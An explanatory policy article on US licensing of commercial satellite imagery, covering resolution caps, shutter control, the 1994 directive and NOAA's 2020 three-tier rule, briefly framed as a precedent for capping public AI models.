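# US licensing of commercial satellite imagery: resolution caps, shutter control and what they imply for capping public AI models

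## What imaging satellites sell, and why the United States began to license them

Commercial satellite imagery consists of pictures of the Earth that private companies take from orbit and sell. To operate an imaging satellite, an American company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), an agency of the Commerce Department. Through these licences the government has limited how sharp a picture a company may sell to anyone but the government (a resolution cap) and what the company may show of Israel. It has also kept the power to order a company to stop collecting or selling pictures of an area for a time (shutter control). The public has often had worse pictures than the technology allowed, while selected customers had better ones. Capping the capability of public AI models while chosen users get a stronger version would be a similar policy, and the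 satellite controls provide three decades of history to examine.

### What the customer buys

Most imaging satellites record sunlight that the ground reflects. They usually carry a sharp black-and-white ("panchromatic") sensor and a coarser colour ("multispectral") sensor that also picks up infrared. Radar satellites send out their own signal and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud. Nearly all radar satellites use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along the satellite's path so that a small antenna performs like a much larger one. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (January 2002) described radar as more complex, more costly and slower to develop than optical technology. Early arguments over licensing were mostly about optical images.

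Buyers compare optical satellites first of all by ground sample distance (GSD), the width on the ground of one image pixel. A smaller number means a sharper picture. The relation is one of similar triangles, with the telescope at the point where they meet:

GSD = altitude × detector pixel size ÷ focal length

WorldView-3, an American satellite launched in August 2014, has an altitude of 617 km, a focal length of 16.0 m and 42,500 panchromatic pixels side by side, according to the imagery reseller Apollo Mapping. It photographs a strip of ground 13.1 km wide, according to eoPortal's *WorldView-3*, an entry in an online catalogue of missions, and 13.1 km divided by 42,500 is 0.308 m per pixel. Under the formula, that implies a detector pixel of about 8 micrometres. Using this value, the formula gives 617,000 m × 0.000008 m ÷ 16 m = 0.31 m, which matches the figure on the European Space Agency's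 *WorldView-3* page.

An engineer who wants a sharper picture can fly the satellite lower, shrink the detector pixels or lengthen the telescope. But a lower orbit narrows the strip of ground the satellite can photograph, and smaller pixels or a longer telescope stop helping once the mirror's size limits sharpness. From 617 km, WorldView-3's 1.1 m mirror blurs a point of green light over roughly a third of a metre of ground. Taking much sharper pictures from that height requires a bigger mirror, which makes the satellite heavier and more expensive.

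Satellite companies sell timing as well as sharpness. A customer can buy an old picture from the archive or pay for "tasking", which means ordering the satellite to take a new one. Tasking orders compete for limited capacity. WorldView-3 can collect up to 680,000 square kilometres a day, by ESA's figures, or a little under half a percent of the Earth's land. The revisit rate, or how soon the satellite can photograph the same place again, depends on how sharp a picture the customer needs. At 40° latitude, Apollo Mapping lists a revisit of under a day for 1 m pictures, taken at a steep slant, but 4.5 days for pictures taken within 20° of straight overhead. The data sheet in European Space Imaging's *WorldView-3* (2020) gives a GSD no worse than 0.34 m for pictures within that 20° limit.

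The last factor is the delay between taking an image and delivering it to the customer. In the 1990s, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the coming generation of satellites would deliver images in days, rather than the weeks or months buyers were used to. European Space Imaging, which sells WorldView-3 images, now advertises near real-time delivery through an antenna in Germany.

For military purposes, the delay can matter as much as the GSD. A month-old picture of an airfield shows the runways, but it takes a picture from this morning to show which aircraft are there now. Vedda (2017), in *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing*, a paper for a federally funded space research centre, lists the selling points as spatial and spectral resolution, revisit frequency, timeliness and direct download from the satellite, and observes that a government may want to limit these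 same features. A regulator who limits any of them to make the product safer also makes it worse for paying customers.

### What sharpness means on the ground

Halving the GSD puts four times as many pixels on the same object, because GSD is the length of a pixel's side on the ground and the pixel count depends on the pixel's area. A car 5 m long and 2 m wide covers 10 square metres. At 2 m GSD each pixel covers 4 square metres, so the car covers 2.5 pixels. At 0.5 m it covers 40, and at 0.31 m about 104. The table also includes two military objects of assumed size, a fighter aircraft in a box of 15 m by 10 m and a warship of 150 m by 20 m.

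| GSD | Example | Pixels on the car | Pixels on the fighter | Pixels on the warship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | Landsat, 1980s | 0.01 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 10 m | SPOT, 1986 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 2 m | Russian imagery, early 1990s | 2.5 | 38 | 750 |
| 1 m | Ikonos, 1999 (nominal) | 10 | 150 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 m | for comparison | 40 | 600 | 12,000 |
| 0.31 m | WorldView-3, 2014 | 104 | 1,560 | 31,200 |

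Detecting an object means seeing that something is there, and identifying it means saying what it is. The interpretation of pixel counts below is rough and is not an official scale. Contrast, shadow and what analysts already know about the place also affect what they can detect or identify.

At 30 m resolution, an analyst can find large installations and large events. The Congressional Research Service notes that during the Gulf War, Landsat and the French satellite SPOT monitored the oil-field fires in Kuwait and other events of military interest. At 10 m, runways and harbours are clearly visible. A warship is detectable, though probably not identifiable, and a fighter jet is only one or two pixels, so it is easy to miss. At 2 m, the analyst can count the aircraft on an apron and tell large ones from small ones, but a single vehicle is at most a speck.

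Individual vehicles become reliably visible at a resolution of around 1 m, the level disputed in the 1990s. James Frey, president of the optics maker Litton Itek, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that pictures at that level would show buildings, cars, trees and industrial facilities. Images at 1 m also show the shape of an aircraft's wings, which allows a fair guess at its type. Telling a tank from a lorry probably takes nearer 0.5 m, and telling one model of tank from another takes 0.3 m or better. Colour images are much coarser. WorldView-3's colour pixels are 1.24 m wide, so a car covers only six or seven of them.

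Under a cap on GSD, a place still appears in the imagery, but starting with the smallest, some objects that could be identified can only be detected, and some that could only be detected can no longer be seen.

### From Landsat to the Act of 1992

The American government built the first civilian system, Landsat, and NASA launched its first satellite in 1972 as an experiment. Farmers, geologists and mapmakers found uses for the pictures. The Reagan administration then decided that a private company could run the programme better and more cheaply. Three studies for the Commerce Department had warned that the market was not ready, according to Thompson's doctoral dissertation, *A Political History of U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing, 1984-2007* (2007), the fullest account of the episode used here. Congress still passed the Land Remote Sensing Commercialization Act in July 1984. The following year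 EOSAT, a partnership of RCA and Hughes Aircraft, began operating the satellites and marketing their pictures, while the government kept ownership.

The Act required EOSAT to sell to everyone on the same terms, so it could not offer discounts to large buyers. Government funding was uncertain from year to year. EOSAT raised its prices to compensate, demand fell, and between 1984 and 1988 its revenues never exceeded NOAA's 1984 revenues.

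Meanwhile, other countries had started selling satellite images. France launched SPOT in 1986 with a GSD of 10 m, compared with Landsat's 30 m, which puts nine times as many pixels on any object. Thompson compares the effect on American policymakers to the shock of Sputnik. Russia, whose military the American spy satellites had been built to watch, offered images at 5 m from the late 1980s and at 2 m in the early 1990s. The 2 m images were the sharpest on open sale anywhere, with twenty-five times as many pixels on a target as SPOT's.

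Congress answered with the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of October 1992, which returned Landsat to government control and authorised the Secretary of Commerce to license private companies to operate their own imaging satellites. The House bill opened with a finding that American leadership in the field had "eroded significantly". At a Senate hearing that May, Al Gore, then a senator, called the way the government had commercialised Landsat "a nonsensical decision".

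Most accounts treat 1992 as the year the government first allowed private imaging satellites. Thompson correctly objects that the 1984 Act already contained the power to license them, in almost the same words. He concludes that companies held back in the 1980s because there was no market for the pictures and no mapping software that could use them. Vedda instead blames the 1984 Act, calling it too restrictive and too focused on Landsat. The two explanations are partly compatible, since a rule against volume discounts is a legal restriction that would also have made a thin market thinner. But the licensing clause barely changed between the two Acts, and yet only EOSAT came forward in the 1980s, while applications arrived quickly after October 1992. Major changes in between included French and Russian sales and the end of the Cold War, which left American makers of spy-satellite parts looking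 for civilian customers.

### The bargain of 1994

The new Act left open what the government would permit. By late 1993 several companies wanted to sell images with a resolution of about 1 m, sharper than anything on the open market, but could not find out whether the government would allow it. Aviation Week (1993) reported in November that an alliance of three companies had become the latest to propose such a venture, while the intelligence agencies argued among themselves over whether to allow it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held a hearing on the question on 17 November and published it as *Commercial Imagery* (1993).

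Industry argued against delay. Frey, who was due to testify that day, warned that it would let several foreign countries capture a market that American firms could otherwise win through their technological lead. This was a good argument for acting quickly, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that restraint was pointless because others already sold the same thing. If American firms had a lead, nobody else was yet selling what they proposed to sell. American companies were asking to go from the Russians' 2 m resolution to 1 m, which would put four times as many pixels on every aircraft and vehicle.

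In a memo to President Clinton of 3 March 1994, Samuel Berger, the deputy national security adviser, cited a Commerce Department estimate that the industry could be worth $5 billion to $15 billion by the turn of the century. The memo is among the declassified papers attached to The White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994). The press statement issued a week later, now in the Clinton Presidential Library's *PDD/NSC-23* (1994) file, put the existing market at nearly $400 million and forecast that it would grow to a little over $2 billion, or to $15 billion if maps and databases that incorporated satellite pictures were counted. Forecasts that vary sevenfold depending on what is included are not very useful, but these did show that the White House wanted to allow licensing.

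This went against long practice. According to Berger, the government had refused to export imaging satellites, or technology that might help other countries build "spy-like" systems, and had avoided encouraging private American systems that would sell high-quality pictures. Thompson gives a later version of the fear behind this practice, in which a hostile state buys sharp pictures of an American base, picks out the command buildings and aims missiles at them. That November, the Los Angeles Times also asked who would get access to such intelligence and whether still more detailed pictures would follow. In late 1992 the United Arab Emirates had already sought to buy a whole satellite from Frey's company, which alarmed Israel.

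Security officials and their overseers were divided. In April 1993 the Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted an intelligence official who wanted a comprehensive national policy because the issue affected trade and diplomacy as well as defence. Dan Glickman, chairman of the House intelligence committee, was interested in the commercial possibilities. According to the same report, the National Security Agency had spent years blocking sales of fibre-optic cable systems to the Soviet Union because they would make eavesdropping harder, and Washington gave way only after the Soviet Union broke up.

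Berger gave the president several reasons to change course. Businesses and foreign governments had found ordinary uses for good pictures. The technology was also spreading. Russia, France, China, Japan and the European Space Agency already had space industries, and Israel, India, South Africa, Canada and South Korea were developing them. As the technology spread, fewer intelligence methods stayed secret enough to justify withholding exports. This last reason is the most important because it amounts to an admission that the old restrictions had worked only while few countries had the same capability.

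The decision still nearly stalled when the White House pulled the memo back after objections from the State Department and then the Defense Department. On the evening of 8 March Berger reached an agreement with John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, who got a sentence added allowing a cabinet secretary to appeal to the president if the departments disagreed about switching off a satellite. The memo also gained a paragraph on a dispute that the directive would not resolve: agencies disagreed over whether Commerce could grant a licence once Defense or State had found conditions necessary for national security or foreign policy. Todd Stern, the aide who sent Clinton the papers, advised him that the directive would be "very popular with business". Clinton signed it as Presidential Decision Directive 23 on 9 March, and the White House announced it the next day.

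The directive let American companies sell sharp pictures to customers at home and abroad, and the government would look favourably on any satellite whose capabilities were available, or planned, in the world marketplace. In return, the companies had to keep a year's record of what they had tasked their satellites to photograph, notify the government of major agreements with new foreign customers, use a data format the government could read in a crisis, and accept that the government might interrupt their service. The directive set no figure for GSD. Vedda thinks this was wise, since the drafters knew the technology would keep improving. He also notes that the marketplace test, read literally, would have kept American firms permanently behind their competitors, but that in practice the government licensed optical satellites that put them ahead.

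The classified text includes a motive that the public fact sheet left out. The government would restrict exports of sensitive satellite technology because it was against American interests "to assist foreign nations or entities to attain autonomous capabilities". The generous terms for selling pictures may have served the same purpose, since a country that buys its pictures from an American company has less reason to build its own satellite. Washington can also interrupt an American company's service, which it cannot do with a French or Russian company. A dominant American industry would then have been a form of control, serving both commercial and security aims for as long as the dominance lasted. This is an inference from the terms, but it would explain why the Pentagon could accept them.

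The drafters evidently understood that limits on American companies alone would protect less and less as other countries caught up. The directive required the State Department to work out how to approach foreign suppliers about "possible mutual constraints" on access, a requirement that the public fact sheet also omitted.

The Commerce Department licensed Lockheed's Ikonos satellite in April 1994, a month after the announcement. A launch failure destroyed the first Ikonos in April 1999. The second reached orbit that September and became the first commercial satellite to offer pictures at 1 m resolution. In January 2002 the Congressional Research Service found that the American industry had yet to turn a profit and still depended largely on one customer, the federal government.

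## How a licence is granted and its conditions are set

Clinton's 1994 directive left open whether the Commerce Department could license a satellite on terms that the Defense or State Department thought too loose. The departments have since answered that question in an April 2017 memorandum on how they consult and settle disputes, and in a May 2020 licensing rule. Both texts appear in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. They give Commerce the main say over whether a satellite may carry special restrictions, and Defense and State the main say over what those restrictions are.

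### From first contact to a decision

Anyone who operates an imaging satellite from the United States needs a licence, and so does any American person or company that operates one from abroad. Operating means deciding what the instrument photographs. A firm does not need a licence just to rent out a ground station or room on its spacecraft for somebody else's camera.

The applicant first describes its ownership. It must name foreign shareholders only if they hold at least 10% and Americans don't own a majority of the company, but it must always name owners on certain US export-control and sanctions lists. Most of the form covers technical details: the type of sensor, the finest GSD and how it was calculated, the wavelengths recorded, the area the satellite can photograph in an hour or a minute, how far it can swivel, the number of satellites and their orbits, and the location of every control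 centre and receiving station. For an optical camera with a GSD of 5 m or less, the applicant also states how faint a target the sensor can detect.

Officials assess a satellite by what it can do, regardless of how its owner plans to use it. NOAA's rule *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) gives the example of a company that intends to collect images only at 5 m with a satellite capable of 1 m. Officials would assess it as a 1 m satellite. The main answers in the company's application then go into the licence as "material facts", and the company needs approval before it changes any of them.

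The form has no place for a list of customers. In 1994 companies had to notify the government of major agreements with new foreign customers. Under the 2020 rule, a company can contract to sell images to a foreign government through a cloud service without seeking approval or giving notice, according to an example from NOAA. The company needs permission only if the deal changes a material fact, for example by having the satellite send data directly to a new ground station in the customer's country.

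The licensing office, Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs, encourages companies to send in an initial contact form and talk informally before applying. It passes the application to other agencies once it considers the papers ready, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Licensing* page. Commerce then has seven days, after consulting Defense and State, to declare the application complete, and 60 days from that declaration to grant or refuse the licence. The previous rule allowed 120 days. If Commerce gives no decision within the 60 days, the company can demand its licence, and Commerce must issue it within three days unless the two sides agree to more time or Commerce has "specific, credible evidence" that the company will break the rules.

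Such evidence is also the only ground for refusal. NOAA states that Commerce cannot turn down an application because of what the satellite can do or the danger it poses to national security. Officials with concerns about a satellite have to address them through licence conditions.

The office has mostly met its deadlines. By early October 2024 it had issued 11 new licences that year, ten of them within 60 days, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024). But the office also heard at a listening session that the consultation before filing was opaque and unpredictable in length. The 60 days start only when officials accept an application as complete, so the figure excludes this consultation. The office could therefore keep meeting its deadlines even if the consultation took longer.

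### Why the 2006 rule gave way

Under the 2006 rule, a company that applied for a licence to fly a radar satellite waited up to 120 days and might not see the terms until it received the licence. Officials from several departments set the terms in private, based on the risk they saw in that particular satellite. The terms were permanent and could include a resolution cap and limits on where the satellite could send its data.

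NOAA concedes that restricting American companies largely kept the data off the market at first, because they were often the only source. In 2006 there were 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, but an estimated 250 more foreign systems were operating or planned, and over 40 other countries had imaging satellites of some kind.

Radar was the clearest case. Licences limited American companies to radar images with an impulse response (the radar counterpart of GSD) of 0.5 m, while some foreign competitors sold images at 0.24 m. The foreign images therefore showed more than four times as much detail for the same area of ground. Loosening the cap to 0.24 m would have let American companies catch up, but a regulator who relaxes a cap only after foreign firms have passed it guarantees that American industry is, in NOAA's phrase, "no better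 than tied for first place". It also leaves foreign firms free to move ahead again by selling sharper images.

NOAA also suggests that strict rules helped create the foreign competition, because some operators set up abroad to avoid them. It qualifies this with "arguably" and names no company. The weaker claim that Washington could not restrain foreign sellers, whatever their origins, is enough to support the rule change.

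### The draft of 2019 and the final text

The change began in May 2018 with Space Policy Directive-2, in which President Trump ordered Commerce to review its imaging rules. Commerce asked for ideas that June and received nine detailed replies. In May 2019 it published a draft, NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2019), that still sorted satellites by risk, but used technical criteria that would be fixed in advance and open to public comment. Satellites that met the criteria would count as low-risk. All others would count as high-risk and carry permanent conditions, including limits on radar, night-time and short-wave infrared imaging. Commerce also proposed to license cameras orbiting other bodies. The final rule dropped this proposal, which Ground Based Space Matters' *NOAA's Changes to its Remote Sensing Requirements* (2020) discusses under the heading "Abandoning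 the Moon".

The 27 comments on the draft generally welcomed the openness, but companies objected strongly. They said the criteria were so cautious that nearly every commercial satellite would be classed as high-risk, and that writing the conditions into a regulation implied they were permanent. Many commenters thought the draft might set the industry back, perhaps by decades. That sounds exaggerated, since the draft was looser than existing licences in several respects, but the radar proposal helps explain the complaints. According to Breaking Defense, it would have limited radar images to a resolution of 0.25 m and barred companies from transmitting radar data outside the United States. That resolution was twice as sharp as American firms had been allowed before, but still a centimetre coarser than the foreign product.

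Commerce decided against moving the thresholds because every advance in technology or foreign competition would have required another round of rulemaking. Instead it adopted a proposal from several commenters and its own advisory committee to sort satellites by whether someone else already supplied the same data. The final text differed so much from the draft that Commerce invited another 30 days of comments. The rule took effect on 20 July 2020.

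The Pentagon had worried most about two things, according to Breaking Defense: radar satellites that could track targets on the ground, and cameras that could photograph other satellites. It lost the automatic limits on radar. It kept much of its control over photographs of satellites, though companies now had to give five days' notice instead of 30. Its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Uriah Orland, publicly supported the rule, saying the department had been "a full participant in drafting this rule" and that it would help American companies compete while protecting "our most important national security interests". A public statement made after a year of bargaining is poor evidence of what Pentagon officials privately thought, but "most important" does suggest that lesser interests had given way. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy non-profit, judged the rule "probably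 85 percent better than before" for industry and said much of the burden had moved from companies to the national security agencies.

NOAA likewise says that the government used to protect itself by restricting what companies could photograph, but would now have to change its own operations so that the photographs did less harm.

### The three tiers

Within seven days of declaring an application complete, Commerce places the satellite in one of three tiers.

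| Tier | Who else supplies substantially the same data | Conditions in the licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least one supplier that the US does not license | Nine standard conditions |
| 2 | Only US-licensed suppliers | The standard conditions; obeying limited-operations directives; consent and notice before photographing other satellites |
| 3 | Nobody | Everything in Tier 2, plus any temporary conditions |

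The standard conditions mostly repeat what statutes require. A company must obey the law and its licence, offer governments pictures of their own territory on reasonable terms, report launches and malfunctions, admit inspectors and respect the limit on imagery of Israel. Only Tier 2 companies are subject to shutter control, which takes the form of limited-operations directives. A Tier 2 company also needs the written consent of another satellite's registered owner to photograph that satellite at 3 by 3 pixels or more, and must tell Commerce five days ahead.

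The reasoning depends on who else could supply the same pictures if an American company stopped selling them. When a foreign firm offers them, a customer Washington wants to block can buy from that firm, so restricting the American company costs it sales and protects little. In Tier 2 every possible seller holds an American licence, so an order to all of them could cut off the supply worldwide. In Tier 3 the capability is new, and the government has probably not yet worked out how to protect itself against it.

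Most arguments about a satellite's tier will concern two definitions. Data are "available" if someone other than a government can obtain them "readily and consistently". This includes images sold commercially and those a foreign government releases to everyone, such as Europe's Sentinel imagery. Two sets of data are "substantially the same" if one is a market substitute for the other. Officials compare sharpness, the number and width of the colour bands, how often the satellite returns, what time of day it passes over and other technical features. NOAA stresses that officials should judge whether a buyer would accept one product in place of the other, not whether the two pose the same security risk.

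The change in definitions shifted power from Defense and the intelligence agencies to Commerce. Under the 2006 rule, the question was how dangerous a satellite was, which only Defense and the intelligence agencies can judge with much authority. Now the question is whether a customer can already buy the same thing elsewhere, which NOAA calls "a quintessentially commercial question" and Commerce answers. Defense and State can request a different tier, and NOAA allows them to raise security concerns when they do, although the regulation defines the tiers by availability alone. An Assistant Secretary or someone more senior has to make the request, which should deter routine objections.

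A satellite can drop to a lower-numbered tier at any time, but it can rise only if the company asks to change its licence in a way that adds capability. If the one foreign firm selling comparable pictures goes out of business, the American satellite stays in Tier 1, even though shutter control would work again. This was a real concession by the government, because small satellite companies do fail. It assured licensees that the government would not reimpose a restriction on a satellite they had already built and financed. For the same reason, the rule bars Commerce from adding conditions after it has issued a licence.

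According to the 2024 briefing from the Office of Space Commerce, one informal aim in 2020 was to maximise the number of Tier 2 licences. This makes sense, since many Tier 2 licences would mean that American companies led the market and that the government could still halt sales in an emergency. The 1994 directive appears to have had a similar aim, with American dominance serving as a means of control.

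### Temporary conditions

Only a Tier 3 satellite can receive restrictions tailored to it. After Commerce notifies Defense and State, they have 21 days to propose conditions and say how long each should last, up to one year. The year starts when the company first delivers data good enough for officials to judge what the satellite can do, or when Defense or State obtains comparable data from another source, whichever comes first. A delayed launch therefore does not use up any of that year.

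Commerce must then try to write the least restrictive condition possible. It considers whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would work, and whether it covers only data that nobody else supplies. It also considers whether the government could deal with the risk now without the condition, whether something milder would do, and whether the company could remove the risk itself, for instance by changing its design. The regulation obliges Commerce to "accept as final" what Defense or State has determined on each of these criteria, which NOAA calls stringent. The department that wants a restriction therefore largely decides whether it meets the criteria. Commerce can still reject a condition as unlawful or escalate the dispute.

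Extending a condition takes more work. Commerce writes to the Defense and State departments 90 days before the condition expires, and either has 30 days to request an extension. The requesting department must show that the same considerations still justify the restriction, and the company must be told of the request at least 60 days before the expiry date. The ordinary procedure allows two extensions of up to a year each, for a total of three years. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can request more time, and neither may delegate the request. The regulation doesn't limit how often they may ask, so a restriction could in principle outlast several administrations. The main safeguard against this is that one of the two secretaries must personally make the request each year.

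When a condition lapses, the company may sell everything the satellite can produce. Because the data are then available, the satellite moves to Tier 2 even if no competitor has appeared, and it remains subject to shutter control. NOAA expected three years to give the government enough time to protect itself against a new technology. It also expected that, even if that proved too short, foreigners would probably be developing the same capability by then, and a restriction that might become permanent would only encourage them. Defense Daily's *NOAA Eliminates Certain Restrictions on Commercial Remote Sensing Companies* reports that the licensing office cited the three-year maximum when it lifted a group of restrictions in August 2023.

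### Two satellites

Suppose an American company applies to fly an optical satellite with a GSD of 0.5 m. The European company Airbus already sells optical images at least that sharp. If the new satellite's colour bands, coverage and revisit rate are also ordinary, it belongs in Tier 1. Commerce attaches the nine standard conditions, and neither Defense nor State can propose others.

If the company planned a hundred such satellites, it could photograph the same harbour every ten minutes with no change in GSD. A customer who wants to follow ships through the day could not buy a substitute from a firm whose satellite passes once a day. Commerce might well put this system in Tier 3 because of its revisit rate.

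A second company proposes a radar satellite that resolves 0.15 m, when the best foreign radar on sale offers 0.24 m, so it would show about two and a half times as much detail in a given area. By day 7 after the application is complete, Commerce has placed the satellite in Tier 3. By day 28, if both departments use all their time, Defense has asked that the company sell nothing sharper than 0.24 m for a year. Defense should not ask for a cap of 0.5 m, because the condition is supposed to cover only data that nobody else supplies. Commerce has until day 60 to settle the wording and issue the licence.

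The satellite reaches orbit and delivers its first suitable pictures on 1 March 2028. The cap then expires on 1 March 2029, or on 1 March 2031 if Defense obtains both ordinary extensions. If Defense obtains no extension, the company starts selling 0.15 m pictures in March 2029, and its satellite moves to Tier 2.

That June a foreign firm starts selling 0.15 m radar images of similar quality on the open market. Commerce examines the foreign product, consults Defense and State, and notifies the American company that its satellite is now in Tier 1. The company no longer has to follow limited-operations directives. If the foreign firm had started selling the images a year earlier, while the cap was still in force, the satellite would have moved directly from Tier 3 to Tier 1 and the cap would have ended at that point. If the seller had been another American licensee with no temporary condition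 of its own, the satellite would have moved only to Tier 2.

NOAA describes these moves as automatic, but someone has to establish that the foreign images are comparable and that ordinary customers can buy them. Companies have a strong incentive to help, and NOAA invites them on the application form to submit evidence of what others already sell.

### When the departments disagree

The 2017 memorandum sets up a series of committees to settle disputes over a licence. An Operating Committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and the Interior meets first, with the intelligence agencies and the Joint Chiefs of Staff as advisers. A department that disagrees with the outcome has five working days to appeal to an Advisory Committee of Assistant Secretaries, and after that to a Review Board of Under Secretaries. If the Review Board fails to settle the matter, the Secretaries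 talk to each other directly. The national security adviser and the president's science adviser then look for a consensus, and if they find none, the president decides. Disputes over a satellite's tier skip the Operating Committee.

The chair of each of the three committees drafts a licence for the other members to accept or contest. The draft must include the conditions that Defense or State has found necessary, and Commerce may not issue a licence that contradicts those findings while the dispute continues. Commerce therefore cannot overrule the other two departments, which answers the question of 1994. It can only appeal, and the restriction stands if it does not.

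If every level of appeal uses all the time it is allowed, the appeals last about 62 working days, or twelve weeks. Commerce has only 60 calendar days to decide on the application, and the regulation prevails where it conflicts with the memorandum. An applicant could therefore, in principle, demand its licence while the departments were still arguing. The regulation does not make clear whether that licence would include the disputed condition. If it did not, Commerce could not add the condition later, so Defense and State have a strong reason to finish early.

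Companies have a weaker position than any department. A company can appeal within 21 days against a refusal, a tier, a condition or a missed deadline, and can later go to court. It has to show that Commerce acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, or made a clear factual error. It cannot challenge the military or diplomatic judgement behind a condition, such as the Pentagon's view of the danger.

### Monitoring, penalties and changes since 2025

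By 15 October each year, a licensee must certify that every material fact in its licence is still true. It needs approval before changing any of those facts, so a company that moves its control centre in the spring and first reports it in October is admitting to a violation. Licensees also have seven days to report a satellite's launch, its disposal, a serious anomaly or their own insolvency.

Inspectors can visit on 48 hours' notice without suspecting a violation. They may ask a Tier 2 or Tier 3 company to prove that it could encrypt its data immediately if it received a limited-operations directive, and a company that fails is in breach even if no directive has been issued. The office can issue subpoenas, seize records with a warrant and impose civil penalties. It has to persuade a federal court before it can suspend or end a licence against the company's will.

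It is hard to say whether the 2020 rule did what its drafters hoped. According to the Office of Space Commerce briefing, the number of companies holding licences rose from 42 to 54 between 2020 and 2024, while academic licensees fell from 26 to 21 and the office issued fewer new licences. The briefing also lists the effect on the national security agencies as an open question, which is important because the rule left those agencies to absorb the risk.

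The eCFR text, current to 6 August 2026, shows no amendment to the regulation since May 2020. But the power to license has moved. The head of NOAA's satellite service held it in 2020, and the director of the Office of Space Commerce, which is also part of NOAA, and the director of the licensing office hold it now.

The Office of Space Commerce has been designing a certificate for activities that no agency clearly regulates, such as repairing satellites in orbit. Trump called for such a process in an executive order of August 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has promised a "presumption of approval", as *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) reports. The certificate could eventually affect imaging companies, because under the proposal of March 2026 the licensing office might accept it in place of some of its own requirements, or waive them, according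 to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Office of Space Commerce invited companies to volunteer for a trial by 5 October 2026, but a certificate issued in the trial has no direct legal effect, and Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026) notes that participants must still meet the existing imaging-licence requirements.

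## Resolution caps: selling the public a less sharp picture

Until 2020, a satellite company's licence could bar it from selling full-resolution images to ordinary customers. The licence set the finest GSD those customers could buy, and the company had to make any sharper images coarser to match.

### One satellite, two products

GeoEye-1 reached orbit on 6 September 2008 and collected black-and-white images at 0.41 m, sharper than those from any other commercial satellite. SatNews' *GeoEye To Initiate Commercial SatOps Soon For GeoEye-1* (2008) reported that the operator GeoEye's NOAA licence required the company to "resample" the images to 0.5 m for every customer without a government waiver. A GeoEye fact sheet reserved the 0.41 m images for the American government and any foreign governments Washington designated.

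The satellite took pictures at full sharpness for every customer and sent the data down. The company then made the coarser version on the ground before delivery. If the government relaxed the cap, the company could sell sharper pictures without changing the satellite.

GeoEye's satellite took sharper images than the law let it sell to other customers, but its best customer, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which buys imagery for the Pentagon, got them at full resolution. *The GeoEye Mission* (Cheves, 2009) reported that the agency would provide 55% of the company's forecast revenue of $270 million to $280 million that year, and foreign governments another 30%. The cap therefore applied to less than half of the business, though GeoEye still wanted it removed.

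### What resampling removes

To resample an image, a computer lays a coarser grid over it and works out the brightness of each new pixel from the old pixels underneath. The share of pixels left afterwards depends on the square of the ratio between the two GSDs:

share kept = (GSD collected ÷ GSD sold)²

A half-metre cap leaves (0.41 ÷ 0.5)², or 67%, of the pixels GeoEye-1 collects at 0.41 m. For WorldView-3, which collects at 0.31 m, the same cap would leave 38%. A square kilometre that WorldView-3 records in 10.4 million pixels would reach the customer in 4 million.

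The customer can't recover the original image from the file. With GeoEye-1, the file's 4 million brightness values come from nearly 6 million original ones, and many different originals would produce the same file. Software can make the picture look crisper, but it can only estimate the missing detail. The drop in pixel count slightly overstates the loss, because the telescope's blur makes neighbouring pixels in the original partly record the same light.

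The cap reduced detail most in images taken straight down. Each pixel covers more ground when the satellite points away from vertical. From GeoEye-1's altitude of about 680 km, pixel size reaches the 0.5 m cap at roughly 27° from vertical, so images taken at wider angles lost no detail.

In a half-metre image, the 5 m by 2 m car used earlier covers 10 pixels by 4. An analyst can see a vehicle and probably tell a car from a lorry by its length. At 0.41 m the car covers about 12 pixels by 5, which sharpens the outline but will rarely change the analyst's conclusion. At 0.31 m it covers 16 by 6 or 7, enough to start to distinguish the bonnet from the windscreen. At 0.25 m it covers 20 by 8. A 2014 Reuters story, reprinted in *北米連携センター定期報告*, a newsletter from the Japanese research institute NICT, said that at this resolution users can go from identifying a car to identifying its make. That sounds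 optimistic for most cars, since the image has only 160 pixels of the car.

Lower resolution affects objects close to the size of a pixel more. Cheves wrote that GeoEye-1 could see an object the size of a baseball home plate. A plate covers about 0.14 square metres, so at best it fills about four-fifths of a 0.41 m pixel but only a little over half of a 0.5 m pixel. The rest of the pixel records dirt, which makes the plate harder to distinguish. The same would happen to a hatch or a small antenna on a military vehicle.

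### The caps in order

Numerical limits on resolution are older than the industry. A directive that President Carter issued in June 1977 held civilian satellites to 10 m, according to a source that Thompson cites. Clinton's 1994 directive contained no number, and the limits came from individual licences instead. Thompson found that a military writer, J. Todd Black, had misquoted the 1994 directive as a warning about imagery at 1 m or better, and that a later law article repeated the error.

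| When | Sharpest black-and-white image on general sale | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1994 | 1 m | Companies asked to sell at 1 m, and the White House wanted an industry |
| December 2000 | 0.5 m, with a 24-hour delay | To keep American firms ahead as technology improved |
| June 2014 | Whatever the satellites already in orbit collected | DigitalGlobe cited sharper satellites planned abroad |
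| About February 2015 | 0.25 m | Second stage of the 2014 decision |
| July 2020 | No general cap | The new rule sorted satellites by what others already sold |

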